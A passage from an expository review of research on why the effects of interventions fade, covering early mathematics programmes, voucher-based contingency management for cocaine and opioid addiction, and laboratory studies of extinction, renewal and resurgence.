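*On the mechanisms of fadeout*, a meta-analysis of preschool and school programmes, compares this explanation with several others. The researchers predicted the pattern of effects each mechanism should produce, then looked for it in 677 effect sizes from standardised mathematics or reading tests in 42 studies. The results supported the explanation that untreated children catch up because treated children cannot build on what they have learned. For example, a kindergarten teacher may spend months on counting with children who can already count. At least one test went against each of four other explanations: decay of the treated children's skills, changes in who remained in the sample, growth in the spread of scores, and differences in how tests are scaled across ages.

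The evidence against decay can be consistent with the finding of Kang and colleagues that forgetting accounts for a quarter of fadeout, because a child can forget some items while her overall score rises. The overall score does not show which items she has lost. The meta-analysis's conclusions about causes also rest on patterns in effect sizes, not on observation of lessons, so they are more useful for casting doubt on a mechanism than for confirming one.

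The same meta-analysis supported a less familiar explanation, that parents and schools invest less in children after a programme. For example, a parent might stop reading to a child who already reads well. Direct evidence from Head Start is mixed. Currie and Thomas found that black children who had been in Head Start later attended worse schools than other black children. Gelber and Isen, using data from the national randomised study, found that parents of Head Start children later invested slightly more in them, by 3% to 8% of a standard deviation.

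How much catch-up researchers find also depends on how they score the test. Comparison children make their gains lower on the scale, and there is no obvious way to weigh learning to count against learning to add. In *Is intervention fadeout a scaling artifact?*, Wan, Bond and colleagues (2021) rescored a well-known early mathematics trial in many ways, always keeping the children in the same order. Fadeout remained under most of these scorings. They could eliminate or even reverse it only with a scale that few people would choose unless they already wanted that result, one that gave great weight to differences around the level of a typical first grader and almost none to differences elsewhere.

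When the comparison group catches up, the programme leaves no lasting difference in the skill. Bailey and colleagues argue in *Education Next* that catch-up doesn't make education more equal either. Many programmes serve poor children who are behind richer ones, and after catch-up the children in both groups are still behind. Catch-up also cannot explain every case of fadeout, because effects have faded in studies of adults, whose comparison groups had no reason to improve.

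### Lasting differences between children

Repetitive lessons are one possible reason why treated children learn more slowly in kindergarten. Another is that a programme changes what children know without changing the things that determine how fast they learn, such as their home life, general ability or interest in the subject.

Bailey, Watts and colleagues (2014) developed this idea in *State and Trait Effects on Individual Differences in Children's Mathematical Development* to explain why children's early mathematics scores strongly predict their scores many years later, yet the effects of programmes that raise early scores fade. If the predictions reflected cause and effect, about 40% of a programme's effect would remain after five years. But effects shrink by about 60% a year. Only 1% would remain after five years if that rate continued, although researchers don't know whether effects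 level off before then. If the correlations were causal, an early mathematics programme would also help later reading about as much as an early reading programme, which is hard to believe. A simpler explanation is that the same lasting influences affect a child's scores in both subjects and at both ages.

In *Fadeout in an Early Mathematics Intervention*, Bailey and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the effects of existing differences between children from those of unchallenging lessons. The trial involved 779 children from 42 schools with few resources, according to BOLD's *Making early educational interventions last*. The researchers matched treated children with comparison children who had the same score at the end of preschool. The comparison children had reached that score without the programme, and had usually been ahead of their treated matches before preschool began.

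The invented scores below show how this matching divides the fadeout into two parts.

| Group | Average at end of preschool | Average a year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All comparison children | 50 | 70 |
| Treated children | 60 | 74 |
| Comparison children matched to the treated children | 60 | 78.3 |

The programme's effect falls from 10 points to 4, a fadeout of 6 points. If kindergarten lessons are too easy for children who arrive with 60 points, they should also slow the matched comparison children, who arrive with the same score without having been in the programme. These children's lead over the average comparison child shrinks from 10 points to 8.3, which accounts for 1.7 points (28%) of the fadeout. The other 4.3 points (72%) are the amount by which the treated children fell behind the matched children. Easy lessons cannot explain this part, because both groups started kindergarten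 equally advanced.

In the real trial, the matched comparison children learned more during the following year, and Bailey and his colleagues attributed about 72% of the fadeout to differences that existed before the programme. The true share could be higher, because some comparison children probably reached the matching score by luck and fell back the next year, and the method would count their fall as an effect of the lessons.

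The differences behind the 72% disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the children's earlier achievement, so the figure does not show that they are inborn or permanent. The matched comparison children may have known more to begin with, including things the programme did not cover, which a later programme could perhaps teach. Bailey told BOLD that the study was better at ruling out an explanation than at proposing a solution.

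This figure is also compatible with Kang and colleagues' estimate that forgetting accounts for a quarter of fadeout, although the two add up to nearly 100% only by coincidence. Bailey and colleagues measured how much of the fadeout came from differences between children with equal scores. Those differences can include forgetting, since a treated child may fall behind an untreated child with the same score because she forgets more, learns less, or both.

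*Does Early Mathematics Intervention Change the Processes Underlying Children's Learning?* also tests the idea, using a statistical model to divide mathematics achievement into a relatively stable part and a part specific to each testing occasion. A preschool mathematics programme had a large effect on the occasion-specific part and none on the stable part. This fits the theory but is limited as an explanation, because any effect that fades quickly will appear mainly in the occasion-specific part, whatever made it fade.

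### Choosing a skill that will last

Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Persistence and Fadeout in the Impacts of Child and Adolescent Interventions* that effects are most likely to last for "trifecta" skills, which meet three conditions. The skill must be malleable, so that a programme can improve it. It must be fundamental, so that later skills or success in adult life depend on it. And children must be unlikely to learn it without the programme, because later schooling may otherwise erase their head start.

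Few skills meet all three conditions. Basic reading and arithmetic are malleable and fundamental, but schools teach them to everyone for those reasons. Conscientiousness matters throughout life and many people never develop much of it, but it is hard to teach. A programme could teach children Aramaic, which they would not otherwise learn, but hardly anything in their later lives would depend on it.

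The proposed list of trifecta skills is therefore short. It includes advanced academic and vocational skills, children's beliefs about whether intelligence can grow and, for children in very harsh conditions, targets such as better nutrition. In their 2020 review, Bailey and colleagues still found the list plausible, but they acknowledged that all three properties are matters of degree, hard to measure and different across populations. They also noted that personality and general ability, which the list leaves out as too hard to change, seem to respond to a person's surroundings. The proposal is useful for spotting programmes that are likely to fade, but nobody has shown that it can identify those that will last.

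The closest thing to a large test concerns only the condition that children would not otherwise learn the skill. Rosengarten and colleagues classified 159 measures from 54 programmes by whether the skill had a ceiling or was open-ended, a distinction the reading researcher Scott Paris drew in 2005 using the terms "constrained" and "unconstrained". They followed 223 effects and found that gains in open-ended skills lasted no longer than gains in skills with a ceiling.

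Earlier reviews also gave little support to the theory that unconstrained gains last longer. In Suggate's 2016 meta-analysis of 71 reading programmes, the effects of phonics teaching faded and those of comprehension teaching lasted, as the theory predicts. But the effects of training in phonemic awareness, the ability to hear the separate sounds in words, also lasted fairly well, although this may be the most constrained reading skill. In Fikrat-Wevers and colleagues' review of programmes that involved children's families, effects on letter knowledge and awareness of sounds fell from 0.48 to 0.22 SD, so 46% persisted. Effects on vocabulary and other comprehension-related skills fell from 0.51 to 0.09 SD, so only 18% persisted.

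These results don't rule out a difference over longer periods. Six to twelve months may be too short for the comparison children to master a constrained skill, and Rosengarten and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes classify the same skill differently. But the results give programme designers reason to doubt that switching from letters to vocabulary will by itself make gains last.

### Whether better schools sustain the gains

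Many educators blame fadeout on the schools that children enter after a programme. According to the sustaining-environments hypothesis, early gains last when good later teaching builds on them. The later teaching must do more for children who took the programme than for those who did not, so good schools that help everyone equally are not enough. Economists call this extra benefit to programme children dynamic complementarity. The opposite, dynamic substitutability, occurs when later teaching does more for children who missed the programme.

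The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from a 2019 study by Rucker Johnson and Kirabo Jackson, which used differences in when and where Head Start and school funding grew in the United States between the 1960s and 1980s. Head Start had larger effects on education and adult earnings for children whose elementary schools also received more money under court orders. Bailey and colleagues consider this compelling evidence of complementarity, though it does not show why the combination worked. Better-funded schools may have built on the children's skills, or they may have helped in some way that tests do not measure.

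In *Education Next*, Bailey and colleagues describe an experiment by Pedro Carneiro and colleagues that randomly assigned pupils to classrooms throughout elementary school. The benefits of having an effective teacher faded just as much for pupils who had another effective teacher the following year. This is a stronger test of whether a good teacher preserves earlier gains, because pupils were randomly assigned to both teachers. The finding doesn't contradict Johnson and Jackson, who studied years of extra funding and outcomes in adulthood.

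In a meta-analysis of such comparisons, Bailey, Jenkins and Alvarez-Vargas found that the effects of early programmes were no more likely to last when children went on to better schooling. The average additional benefit was about zero. However, few of the studies had randomly assigned either the early programme or the later schooling. In some, preschool appeared to harm children, probably because those who attended had been worse off from the start. The result is good evidence against a large, general benefit, but there could still be a benefit in particular kinds of school.

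Studies of two unrelated events in a child's life avoid some of these problems and tend to find substitutability. Denmark introduced a preschool programme and a nurse-visiting programme in different places at different times. Each led children to get more education, but children who had both did no better than children who had one. In Bangladesh, a randomised trial gave vitamin A to infants, some of whose mothers had lived through a tornado while pregnant. The vitamin reduced the harm from the tornado. In both cases, the later help was most useful to children who lacked an earlier advantage.

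Good schools can make an effect fade faster. Suppose there are 30 number skills to learn, and at the end of preschool treated children have 20 and comparison children have 10. A weak kindergarten that teaches each child 30% of the skills she lacks narrows the gap from 10 skills to 7, while a strong one that teaches 80% narrows it to 2.

| Kindergarten | Treated children, a year later | Comparison children, a year later | Remaining gap | Persistence rate |
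| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 23 | 16 | 7 | 70% |
| Strong | 28 | 26 | 2 | 20% |

A preschool programme's effect fades faster in a strong kindergarten than in a weak one, even though every child is better off in the strong one. Children who did not attend the programme have more left to learn, so they gain more from good teaching of the basics, which narrows the gap. To preserve the gap, a school would have to spend more time on material that only the better-prepared children could follow, and few people want kindergartens to neglect the children who most need help.

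*Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs* (Watts, Botvin and colleagues, 2026) examined fadeout in four trials of Building Blocks, with 3,381 children in 166 schools. The trials had grouped similar schools before randomly assigning them, so the researchers could treat each of the 41 groups as a small experiment. On average, the effect fell from 0.26 SD at the end of preschool to 0.10 SD a year later. It faded faster where the comparison children learned more in kindergarten. Among groups with equal initial effects, each additional SD of learning by the comparison children was associated with a follow-up effect 0.53 SD smaller.

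Part of this relationship comes from the way it was calculated. The comparison children's follow-up scores are used to calculate both how much they learned and how much of the programme's effect remains. If they happen to do well on the test day, they will seem to have learned a lot and the effect will look small, even if their kindergarten was ordinary. Average learning across both groups is a fairer measure of the school, because a lucky day for the treated children makes the effect look larger instead. With that measure, the relationship was slightly weaker (−0.45 SD) and no longer statistically significant. The results point towards faster fadeout in better schools but don't establish it, and they don't support the view that better schools generally sustain the gains.

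Schools may be able to slow fadeout by building on the particular programme the children took. In the Building Blocks trial that Bailey and his colleagues analysed, a third group of children had kindergarten teachers who were trained to continue the preschool work. BOLD reports that the effect faded less in this group. But the comparison children's teachers had no such training, so this group may have kept more of its lead because it was still receiving extra support.

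## Abstinence after rewards for it stop

Contingency management, in which a clinic pays patients for abstinence, is one of the simplest cases of withdrawn support because the clinic knows exactly what it withdraws and on which day. That is rarely true of a school programme. Fadeout after payments end is hard to study, however, because most researchers stopped measuring abstinence at about the same time.

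### From a urine test to a reward

*Randomized clinical trial examining duration of voucher-based reinforcement therapy for cocaine abstinence* (Kirby, Carpenedo and colleagues, 2013) studied 130 adults who were taking methadone for opioid addiction but still used cocaine. While the programme ran, patients gave a urine sample every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Staff watched, checked the sample for tampering, and tested it for a substance that the body makes from cocaine. Patients who passed received a voucher, which they could exchange for gift certificates or other goods.

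The first clean sample earned $2.50. Each further clean sample in a row earned $1.25 more than the last, up to $40, and every third one brought a $10 bonus. A patient who never missed or failed a test would have earned the following amounts over 12 weeks.

| Clean samples in a row | Voucher for that sample | Total earned, with bonuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 3 (one week) | $5.00 | $21.25 |
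| 12 (four weeks) | $16.25 | $152.50 |
| 31 | $40.00 | $758.75 |
| 36 (12 weeks) | $40.00 | $978.75 |

A positive or missed sample earned nothing and reset the next voucher to $2.50. After five clean samples in a row, the value returned to the highest amount the patient had reached. Suppose a patient gives 12 clean samples and then uses cocaine before the thirteenth. If she had stayed clean, her next six samples would have earned $123.75. Instead she earns nothing for the first and a total of $25 for the other five if they are clean, so the lapse costs her nearly $100, not counting bonuses. A lapse in the first week would have cost far less. Patients with long streaks therefore have the most to lose by using cocaine, but this deterrent ends when the vouchers stop.

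Few patients earned close to the maximum in rewards. Those on the 12-week programme averaged $43 a month, or 13% of the maximum. Patients who never managed a full week of abstinence earned about 46 cents a month.

Other programmes offer a chance of a prize instead of a fixed payment. Hodgins, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement*, describe a version that patients at two Canadian clinics could use online. Patients who met their goal of attending treatment drew slips from a virtual bowl of 500 and could exchange winning slips for gift cards. The number of draws rose with each consecutive success, up to 14, and dropped back after a failure. To get patients started, the programme guaranteed one $20 prize for meeting the goal two weeks running. Patients won an average of $59 over three months. The researchers excluded anyone with a gambling problem. Many other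 programmes award draws for clean urine or breath samples.

### While the rewards run

In *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder*, Bolívar and colleagues (2021) pooled trials in patients taking medication such as methadone. The effect on abstinence from cocaine and other stimulants was d = 0.70. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.49 to 0.92. Eighteen of the 22 stimulant trials found a significant increase in abstinence.

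Bolívar and colleagues found an average effect on abstinence of 0.58 across all kinds of drugs. The effect was 0.78 for cigarettes, 0.58 for illicit opioids, and 0.46 when patients had to give up several drugs at once. Ainscough and colleagues had found no evidence of an effect on illicit opioids in 2017, but they had only two trials that targeted these drugs, compared with 11 for Bolívar and colleagues.

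Trials that offered more money per day had larger effects, but longer programmes did no better than shorter ones. Patients seem to respond to the size of the reward, which gives some reason to expect them to respond to its removal too.

### After the last payment

Several meta-analyses have found that the advantage shrinks or disappears within months. In *Contingency management for treatment of substance use disorders* (2006), Prendergast and colleagues pooled 47 comparisons from studies published between 1970 and 2002. The average effect was 0.42, and it declined after treatment. Benishek, Dugosh and colleagues reviewed trials of prize draws in 2014 and found that the effect fell from 0.46 at the end of treatment to 0.33 by three months and −0.09 at six months. *Follow-up treatment effects of contingency management and motivational interviewing on substance use* (2017) reports a significant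 effect at three months but not at later follow-ups.

Bolívar and colleagues obtained follow-up results from only seven of their 74 trials, six on abstinence and one on whether patients took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of opioids. The pooled effect was 0.02. They concluded that the treatment had no effect once the rewards stopped.

*Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment Based on Objective Indicators of Abstinence* (Ginley, Pfund and colleagues, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion. It pooled 23 trials that tested patients' urine up to a year after the rewards ended. The odds ratio for abstinence was 1.22, with a confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.44. If 40% of comparison patients gave a clean sample, about 45% of contingency management patients would. Ginley and colleagues argue that insurers should pay for the treatment partly because its benefits last.

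These results are easier to compare on one scale. A common approximation turns an odds ratio into a difference in SDs:

d ≈ ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π

For an odds ratio of 1.22, this gives 0.199 × 0.551 = 0.11, with a confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.20.

| Meta-analysis | Effect at end of treatment (d) | Effect after rewards stopped (d) | Trials with a follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benishek and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.33 by three months | 9 |
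| Benishek and colleagues | 0.46 | −0.09 at six months | 6 |
| Bolívar and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.02 at the longest follow-up | 7 |
| Ginley and colleagues | not part of the analysis | 0.11 at follow-ups of up to a year | 23 |

The conclusions differ more than the estimates. The confidence interval for Bolívar and colleagues' follow-up effect runs from −0.16 to 0.21, which easily includes Ginley and colleagues' estimate of 0.11. It is also consistent with about a third of the end-of-treatment effect persisting. Seven trials are too few to distinguish a small lasting benefit from none. The lower end of Ginley and colleagues' interval is barely above no effect.

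### Why the reviews disagree

Contingency management may look worse at follow-up partly because some of the therapies it is compared with go on working after they end. *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management* (Peter, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial with 120 cocaine-dependent patients that shows how large the difference at follow-up could be. With contingency management, 63% were abstinent at 17 weeks, 40% at 26 weeks and 44% at a year. With CBT, the figures were 33%, 64% and 81%. In a second trial, with methadone patients, contingency management was ahead at 16 weeks, but at 26 weeks 47% of its patients gave clean samples, compared with 53% of CBT patients.

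However, given their comparison treatments, Benishek and colleagues should have been more likely than Ginley and colleagues to find an advantage. Nearly half of the comparison groups in Ginley and colleagues' review received an active therapy, such as CBT or a 12-step programme. Benishek and colleagues compared prize draws with usual treatment, which should be easier to beat. Yet they found no advantage at six months, while Ginley and colleagues found a small one.

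The timing of the follow-ups explains more of the difference. Benishek and colleagues separated early follow-ups from later ones, but Ginley and colleagues' main estimate combines everything up to a year. Their median follow-up was 24 weeks, so about half of the results came from the first five or six months. An advantage that lasted three months and then vanished could still produce a positive average. Their result is therefore good evidence that some benefit continues after the rewards stop, but weak evidence that it lasts a year.

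The outcome measures also differ. At the end of treatment, Bolívar and colleagues used the longest streak of abstinence wherever a trial reported it. One lapse in the middle of a 12-week programme can halve a patient's streak while barely changing her share of clean samples. A urine test at follow-up detects only use in the previous few days, so part of the apparent drop from 0.58 to 0.02 could come from changing the measure. Ginley and colleagues used only laboratory tests because patients may not report their drug use honestly, but each test still covers only a short period.

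Missing samples cause a less visible problem. Kirby and colleagues' patients gave only about half of the samples due while vouchers were available, and the researchers counted those missing as positive. Other researchers analyse only the patients who provide data, as *Effectiveness and safety of psychosocial interventions* (Halicka, Parkhouse and colleagues, 2025) did in most of its analyses of cannabis treatment. The two methods give very different answers in the invented example below, which has 100 patients in each group.

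| Group | Gave a sample | Clean samples | Abstinent, counting missing samples as positive | Abstinent, among samples given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vouchers | 80 | 48 | 48% | 60% |
| No vouchers | 50 | 30 | 30% | 60% |

The voucher patients have a reason to come in when they are clean, so with the first method, better attendance may be counted as less drug use. At follow-up, researchers usually pay everyone the same for coming, so the difference in attendance may disappear. The effect would then seem to fade even if nobody's drug use had changed. This did not happen in Kirby and colleagues' trial, where both methods led to the same conclusions, but it could explain some of the variation between trials.

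Differences between the patients may matter too. Everyone in Bolívar and colleagues' review was taking medication for opioid addiction, and many were also using other drugs, while Ginley and colleagues included trials of people addicted only to stimulants. Together, the reviews suggest most of the effect fades within six months. If Ginley and colleagues' estimate is right, perhaps a fifth of it persists for some months (0.11 ÷ 0.58), but the two numbers come from different sets of trials, so this fraction could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

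### Twelve weeks of vouchers or 36

If abstinence fades because the programme is too short, paying for longer should help. Kirby and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 62 patients to 12 weeks of vouchers and 68 to 36 weeks. When the vouchers ended, each group had 12 weeks of aftercare, when each clean sample earned a $1 lottery ticket. The 12-week group then returned to the clinic's usual treatment, which had no fixed consequences for a positive test. Throughout the 48 weeks, every patient could also earn $10 every two weeks for giving a sample, whatever the result. The researchers used these samples to compare the groups after the vouchers had stopped.

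| Weeks | 12-week group | 36-week group | Difference in clean samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–12 | Vouchers | Vouchers | Not significant |
| 13–24 | Lottery tickets | Vouchers | Not significant |
| 25–36 | Usual treatment | Vouchers | 36-week group ahead (odds ratio 2.18) |
| 37–48 | Usual treatment | Lottery tickets | Not significant |

Longer payment increased abstinence while it lasted. In the first 24 weeks, the longest streak of abstinence averaged 5.7 weeks in the 36-week group and 2.7 weeks in the other group. But in the last 12 weeks of the trial, the researchers could no longer detect a difference, even though the 36-week group had received vouchers much more recently and was still earning lottery tickets. The two groups also did about equally well in their respective aftercare periods.

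Even patients who had done very well were at risk of relapse. Fourteen patients, 13 of them in the 36-week group, were abstinent for the last 12 weeks of their vouchers, but only seven stayed abstinent through aftercare.

Tripling the length of the programme produced no detectable extra benefit afterwards, but the trial had no group without vouchers, so it cannot show how much of the benefit persisted in either group. The regular testing may also have helped both groups. *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* (McKay, 2021) describes a randomised study in which participants who were assessed more often and at greater length drank less and had better drug use outcomes, although other studies of such effects had mixed results.

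Ginley and colleagues found that longer programmes led to more abstinence at follow-up. However, length was one of 18 features they examined, and about one in 20 such tests will look significant by chance. Programmes of different lengths also differ in other ways, such as their patients and the size of their rewards. Kirby and colleagues' result comes from a single trial, but random assignment makes it better evidence about the effect of length.

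In some trials with better long-term results, researchers had not withdrawn all of the support. Kirby and colleagues discuss a 2004 trial by Kenneth Silverman and colleagues, in which methadone patients received vouchers for a full year. Abstinence did not drop sharply in the eight weeks after the vouchers ended, but patients could still earn take-home methadone doses by staying abstinent, which spared them daily visits to the clinic.

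McKay describes a more encouraging trial of cocaine patients who had already completed two to four weeks of intensive outpatient treatment. Researchers randomly assigned them to receive 12 weeks of payments for abstinence, five months of CBT, both or neither. Over 18 months, patients who had been offered payments did better, and those who also had CBT did best. CBT may have given them ways to stay abstinent without the money. The result may not apply to people who have just started treatment, because these patients had already shown they would keep coming.

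### Paid work that depends on abstinence

A job can keep rewarding abstinence for much longer than a voucher programme. Silverman developed the therapeutic workplace, which offers training and paid work to people in addiction treatment if they stay off drugs. *Interventions for opioid use disorder during the first year postpartum* describes an early version for unemployed women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. Participants could train for data-entry jobs for three hours every weekday. They could work each day only if they gave a clean urine sample, and their base pay rose with consecutive days of abstinence. *Recovery support services as part of the continuum of care* lists randomised trials in which such workplaces increased abstinence from alcohol, cocaine and opiates.

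DeFulio and Silverman (2011), in *Employment-based abstinence reinforcement as a maintenance intervention*, followed up people who had already achieved sustained abstinence from opiates and cocaine. They then randomly assigned 27 of them to jobs that required continued abstinence and 24 to jobs that did not. Both groups had work, so any difference between them should come from the abstinence requirement. According to *Program Overview*, a summary of research on the workplace, the groups did not differ significantly in cocaine-free samples six and 12 months after the intervention ended.

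This was a favourable test for lasting effects, because the participants had already stopped using drugs and the programme only had to help them stay abstinent. But it was so small that the difference would not have been statistically significant even if 70% of one group and 50% of the other had given clean samples. The result is therefore consistent with either complete fadeout or a substantial benefit.

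Silverman and his colleagues see the workplace as a way to maintain long-term abstinence. On this view, fadeout is a reason to keep the abstinence requirement, much as doctors continue a medicine that controls a chronic disease. Whether a clinic or employer can afford this is a separate question from whether abstinence lasts without it.

### Whether long streaks protect patients

Supporters of contingency management often point out that patients who stay abstinent for longer during treatment are more likely to be abstinent later. Kirby and colleagues cite a study by Higgins and colleagues in which the length of a patient's longest streak of abstinence during treatment predicted abstinence six, nine and 12 months after entering treatment. In Kirby and colleagues' own trial, each extra week of continuous abstinence in the first 24 weeks was associated with 12% higher odds of giving a clean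 sample in the last 12 weeks.

Over ten weeks this compounds to about a 3.1-fold difference in the odds (1.12^10). If a patient with a short streak has a 20% chance of giving a clean sample later, a patient whose streak is ten weeks longer has about a 44% chance.

Longer streaks of abstinence seem to predict better outcomes reliably, but this does not show that lengthening a patient's streak will protect her from relapse. Patients with milder addictions, supportive families or a strong wish to stop tend to have longer streaks, and they would probably do better later even if no clinic had paid them. Kirby and colleagues adjusted for whether patients tested positive for cocaine at the start, but a single test cannot measure all of these differences. The same problem arises with early mathematics scores, which predict later achievement.

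Evidence from the therapeutic workplace supports this doubt. *Program Overview* reports that people who attended more during an introductory period were more likely to abstain from cocaine later. Attendance and abstinence are different behaviors, so the link between them suggests that some people arrive with steadier habits or circumstances.

Kirby and colleagues randomly assigned some patients to have longer to build up a streak, so their trial offers a way to test whether longer streaks cause later abstinence. The 36-week programme added about three weeks to the average streak in the first 24 weeks. If each extra week raised the odds of later abstinence by 12%, those three weeks should have raised them by about 40%. For example, if 30% of samples were clean in the other group, 38% would be clean in the 36-week group. A trial with about 65 patients in each group could easily miss a difference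 of that size.

The lack of an after-effect in this trial therefore doesn't prove that longer streaks are useless, and the 12% figure is not a usable estimate of what an extra week of paid abstinence would achieve. A much larger trial could settle the matter by randomly varying how long patients receive rewards and following them for a year after the last one.

### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

The Substance Use Disorders Center of Excellence (2026) at Case Western Reserve University reviewed studies of contingency management for opioid addiction and found that only a handful had measured outcomes after treatment. It called the long-term effect unclear.

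The Substance Use Disorders Center of Excellence's companion summary of stimulant research (2026) includes two early trials that combined vouchers with the community reinforcement approach. This form of counselling helps patients find work, friends and hobbies that make life without drugs more rewarding. The table gives the percentage of patients abstinent at each assessment.

| Assessment | Trial 1, vouchers and counselling | Trial 1, comparison | Trial 2, vouchers and counselling | Trial 2, comparison |
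| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 72% | 67% | 80% | 75% |
| 9 months | 88% | 69% | 70% | 65% |
| 12 months | 96% | 69% | 65% | 60% |

In the first trial the advantage grew from 5 to 27 percentage points, the opposite of fadeout. Counselling that helps patients build a different life could have this effect, but it could also appear if patients who relapsed stopped coming to assessments. In the second trial, the decline in abstinence from 80% to 65% is not fadeout, because the other group declined just as much and the gap stayed at 5 points. At 12 months that gap is an odds ratio of 1.24, almost the same as Ginley and colleagues' average.

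For cannabis, even the effect at the end of treatment is uncertain, so a persistence rate would mean very little. Halicka and colleagues estimated that adding payments for abstinence to CBT with motivational counselling multiplied the odds of abstinence by 3.78, with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 17.25.

Hodgins and colleagues' Canadian trial followed patients for a year after three months of prize draws for attending treatment. The draws roughly doubled the time patients stayed in treatment, from 30 to 62 days, but the researchers found no difference in substance use during the programme or the follow-up. This is mainly a failure of better attendance to reduce substance use, rather than the fadeout of an earlier benefit. McKay reports a similar result from an earlier trial, in which $10 for each session almost doubled attendance but did not reduce cocaine use. The Canadian trial could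 have missed a modest benefit, because it had only 88 patients, far fewer than the 236 its designers wanted, and relied on patients' own reports of their substance use.

Hodgins and colleagues also mention a recent study in which people with stimulant addiction who received contingency management had lower mortality over a year. If the treatment caused the difference, that would be an important benefit, but it would not show that abstinence lasts. A patient who avoids a fatal overdose during the programme may be alive a year later even if she has gone back to cocaine. And unless patients were randomly assigned to the treatment, those who received it may have been healthier or more stable to begin with.

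Seven of the studies in the 2026 review of opioid addiction examined death or illness, and none found a significant difference. This is weak evidence against an effect on deaths, because trials of contingency management are usually too small to detect a change in mortality. If 2% of patients die in a year, a trial with 60 patients in each group would have, on average, about one death per group.

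## Why old behaviour returns when reinforcement ends

Many patients who receive vouchers for staying off drugs start using again after the vouchers stop, even after months of abstinence. *Why Behavior Change is Difficult to Sustain* (Bouton, 2014) uses laboratory studies of learning to explain why changes in behaviour are often easy to produce but hard to sustain. Much of that research suggests that people and animals keep an old habit in memory after they stop acting on it.

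### Extinction as new learning

Extinction is the decline of a learned behaviour when the reward that maintained it stops. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food gradually stops pressing when the food stops coming. Psychologists use the same word for the decline of learned reactions to signals. An experimenter may sound a tone before a shock until the rat fears the tone, then sound the tone alone until the fear disappears.

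According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers now widely reject the simplest explanation of extinction, that it erases what the animal learned. The Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972, one of the best-known theories of conditioning, assumes this kind of erasure. In the model, a rat's association between a tone and a shock strengthens each time the shock follows the tone and weakens each time it doesn't, so enough tones without shocks would leave the rat as if it had never been trained.

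Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, argues that extinction adds a second lesson without erasing the first. The tone then has two meanings, and the context determines which one the rat retrieves. Context includes the room, the time since training, recent events and any drug in the animal's body. The second lesson depends more on context than the first, so a change of context tends to bring back the older behaviour.

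### Time, place and reminders

Spontaneous recovery is the return of a response just because time has passed. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment by Quirk in which rats learned to fear a signal, went through extinction, and then spent up to 14 days in their home cages. The longer they waited, the more fear they showed when they met the signal again. Nothing in the home cage could have retaught them the fear, so extinction cannot have erased it.

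Bouton thinks rats have trouble recalling extinction once enough time has passed. His colleague Cody Brooks tested this by presenting a brief cue during extinction and again just before the later test. The cue reduced spontaneous recovery, as we would expect if the rats remembered both the original training and extinction and the cue reminded them of extinction.

Renewal is the return of a behaviour outside the setting where extinction took place. In an experiment by Crombag and Shaham, rats pressed a lever for injections of heroin and cocaine for ten sessions. They then had 20 extinction sessions without the drug, some rats in the same chamber and others in a different one. When the rats from the different chamber returned to the original one, they pressed about as often as they had at the start of extinction, although the lever still delivered nothing.

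Longer extinction does not prevent renewal. In one of Bouton's experiments, rats' fear had disappeared after about 20 extinction trials, but it came back in the original chamber even after 84. Other researchers have found renewal after more than 160 trials. Moving the animal to a new place can also revive the response, though usually less strongly than returning it to the original one.

People show renewal too. Mystkowski and colleagues gave students who feared spiders one session of gradual exposure to a tarantula, either in a room or on a patio. A week later, about 30% of their lost distress returned when they met the spider in the other place, compared with 7.5% in the same place. Collins and Brandon repeatedly showed social drinkers a glass of beer in a distinctive room until the drinkers salivated less and felt less urge to drink. In a different room, 69% to 92% of that reduction disappeared.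 Less of the reduction disappeared when the drinkers rated their urges with the same pencil and clipboard as in the exposure sessions.

In reinstatement, the old behaviour returns after the animal gets the original shock or reward again, without the signal or action that used to precede it. A rat that has stopped fearing a tone may fear it again the day after a few shocks with no tone. In Bouton's experiments, this happened only if the shocks came in the chamber where he later tested the tone, which suggests that the rats had learned to expect danger there. A free food pellet or dose of a drug can revive lever pressing in the same way.

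These experiments show that extinction often leaves the original learning intact, but *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* cites evidence that it may also erase some of that learning. The different kinds of return may have different mechanisms. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf* cites experiments in which damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, abolished renewal but not reinstatement. Damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, abolished reinstatement but not renewal or spontaneous recovery.

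### When a replacement behaviour loses its reward

Contingency management rewards patients for an alternative to drug use, so its closest laboratory counterpart is an experiment with two behaviours. *Continuous nicotine exposure does not affect resurgence of alcohol seeking in rats* describes the usual design. A rat first learns to press a lever for a drug. The experimenter then stops the lever from delivering the drug and rewards a different response, so the rat switches to that response. Finally, the experimenter stops rewarding the new response. Resurgence is the rat's return to the old lever, which still delivers nothing.

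In *Effects of Differential Rates of Alternative Reinforcement on Resurgence of Human Behavior* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2017), participants learned a response, which the researchers then stopped rewarding. Two groups could earn rewards for an alternative response, about once a second in the "rich" group and once every three seconds in the "lean" group. A control group received no such rewards. When the researchers stopped all rewards, the old response increased in the rich and lean groups but not in the control group.

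The control group had also gone without rewards for the old response, so time alone cannot explain the increase. The old response rose most in the rich group, but that comparison is less informative because rich rewards had also suppressed it most, so it had the most room to rise.

A voucher programme follows the same sequence. Drug use is the old behaviour, abstinence is the replacement, and the third phase begins when the vouchers stop. If patients behave like Smith and colleagues' participants, drug use will fall most under the most generous vouchers and rebound most when they end. A patient can rebound sharply and still use no more than she would have without treatment, so a larger rebound would not make generous vouchers harmful.

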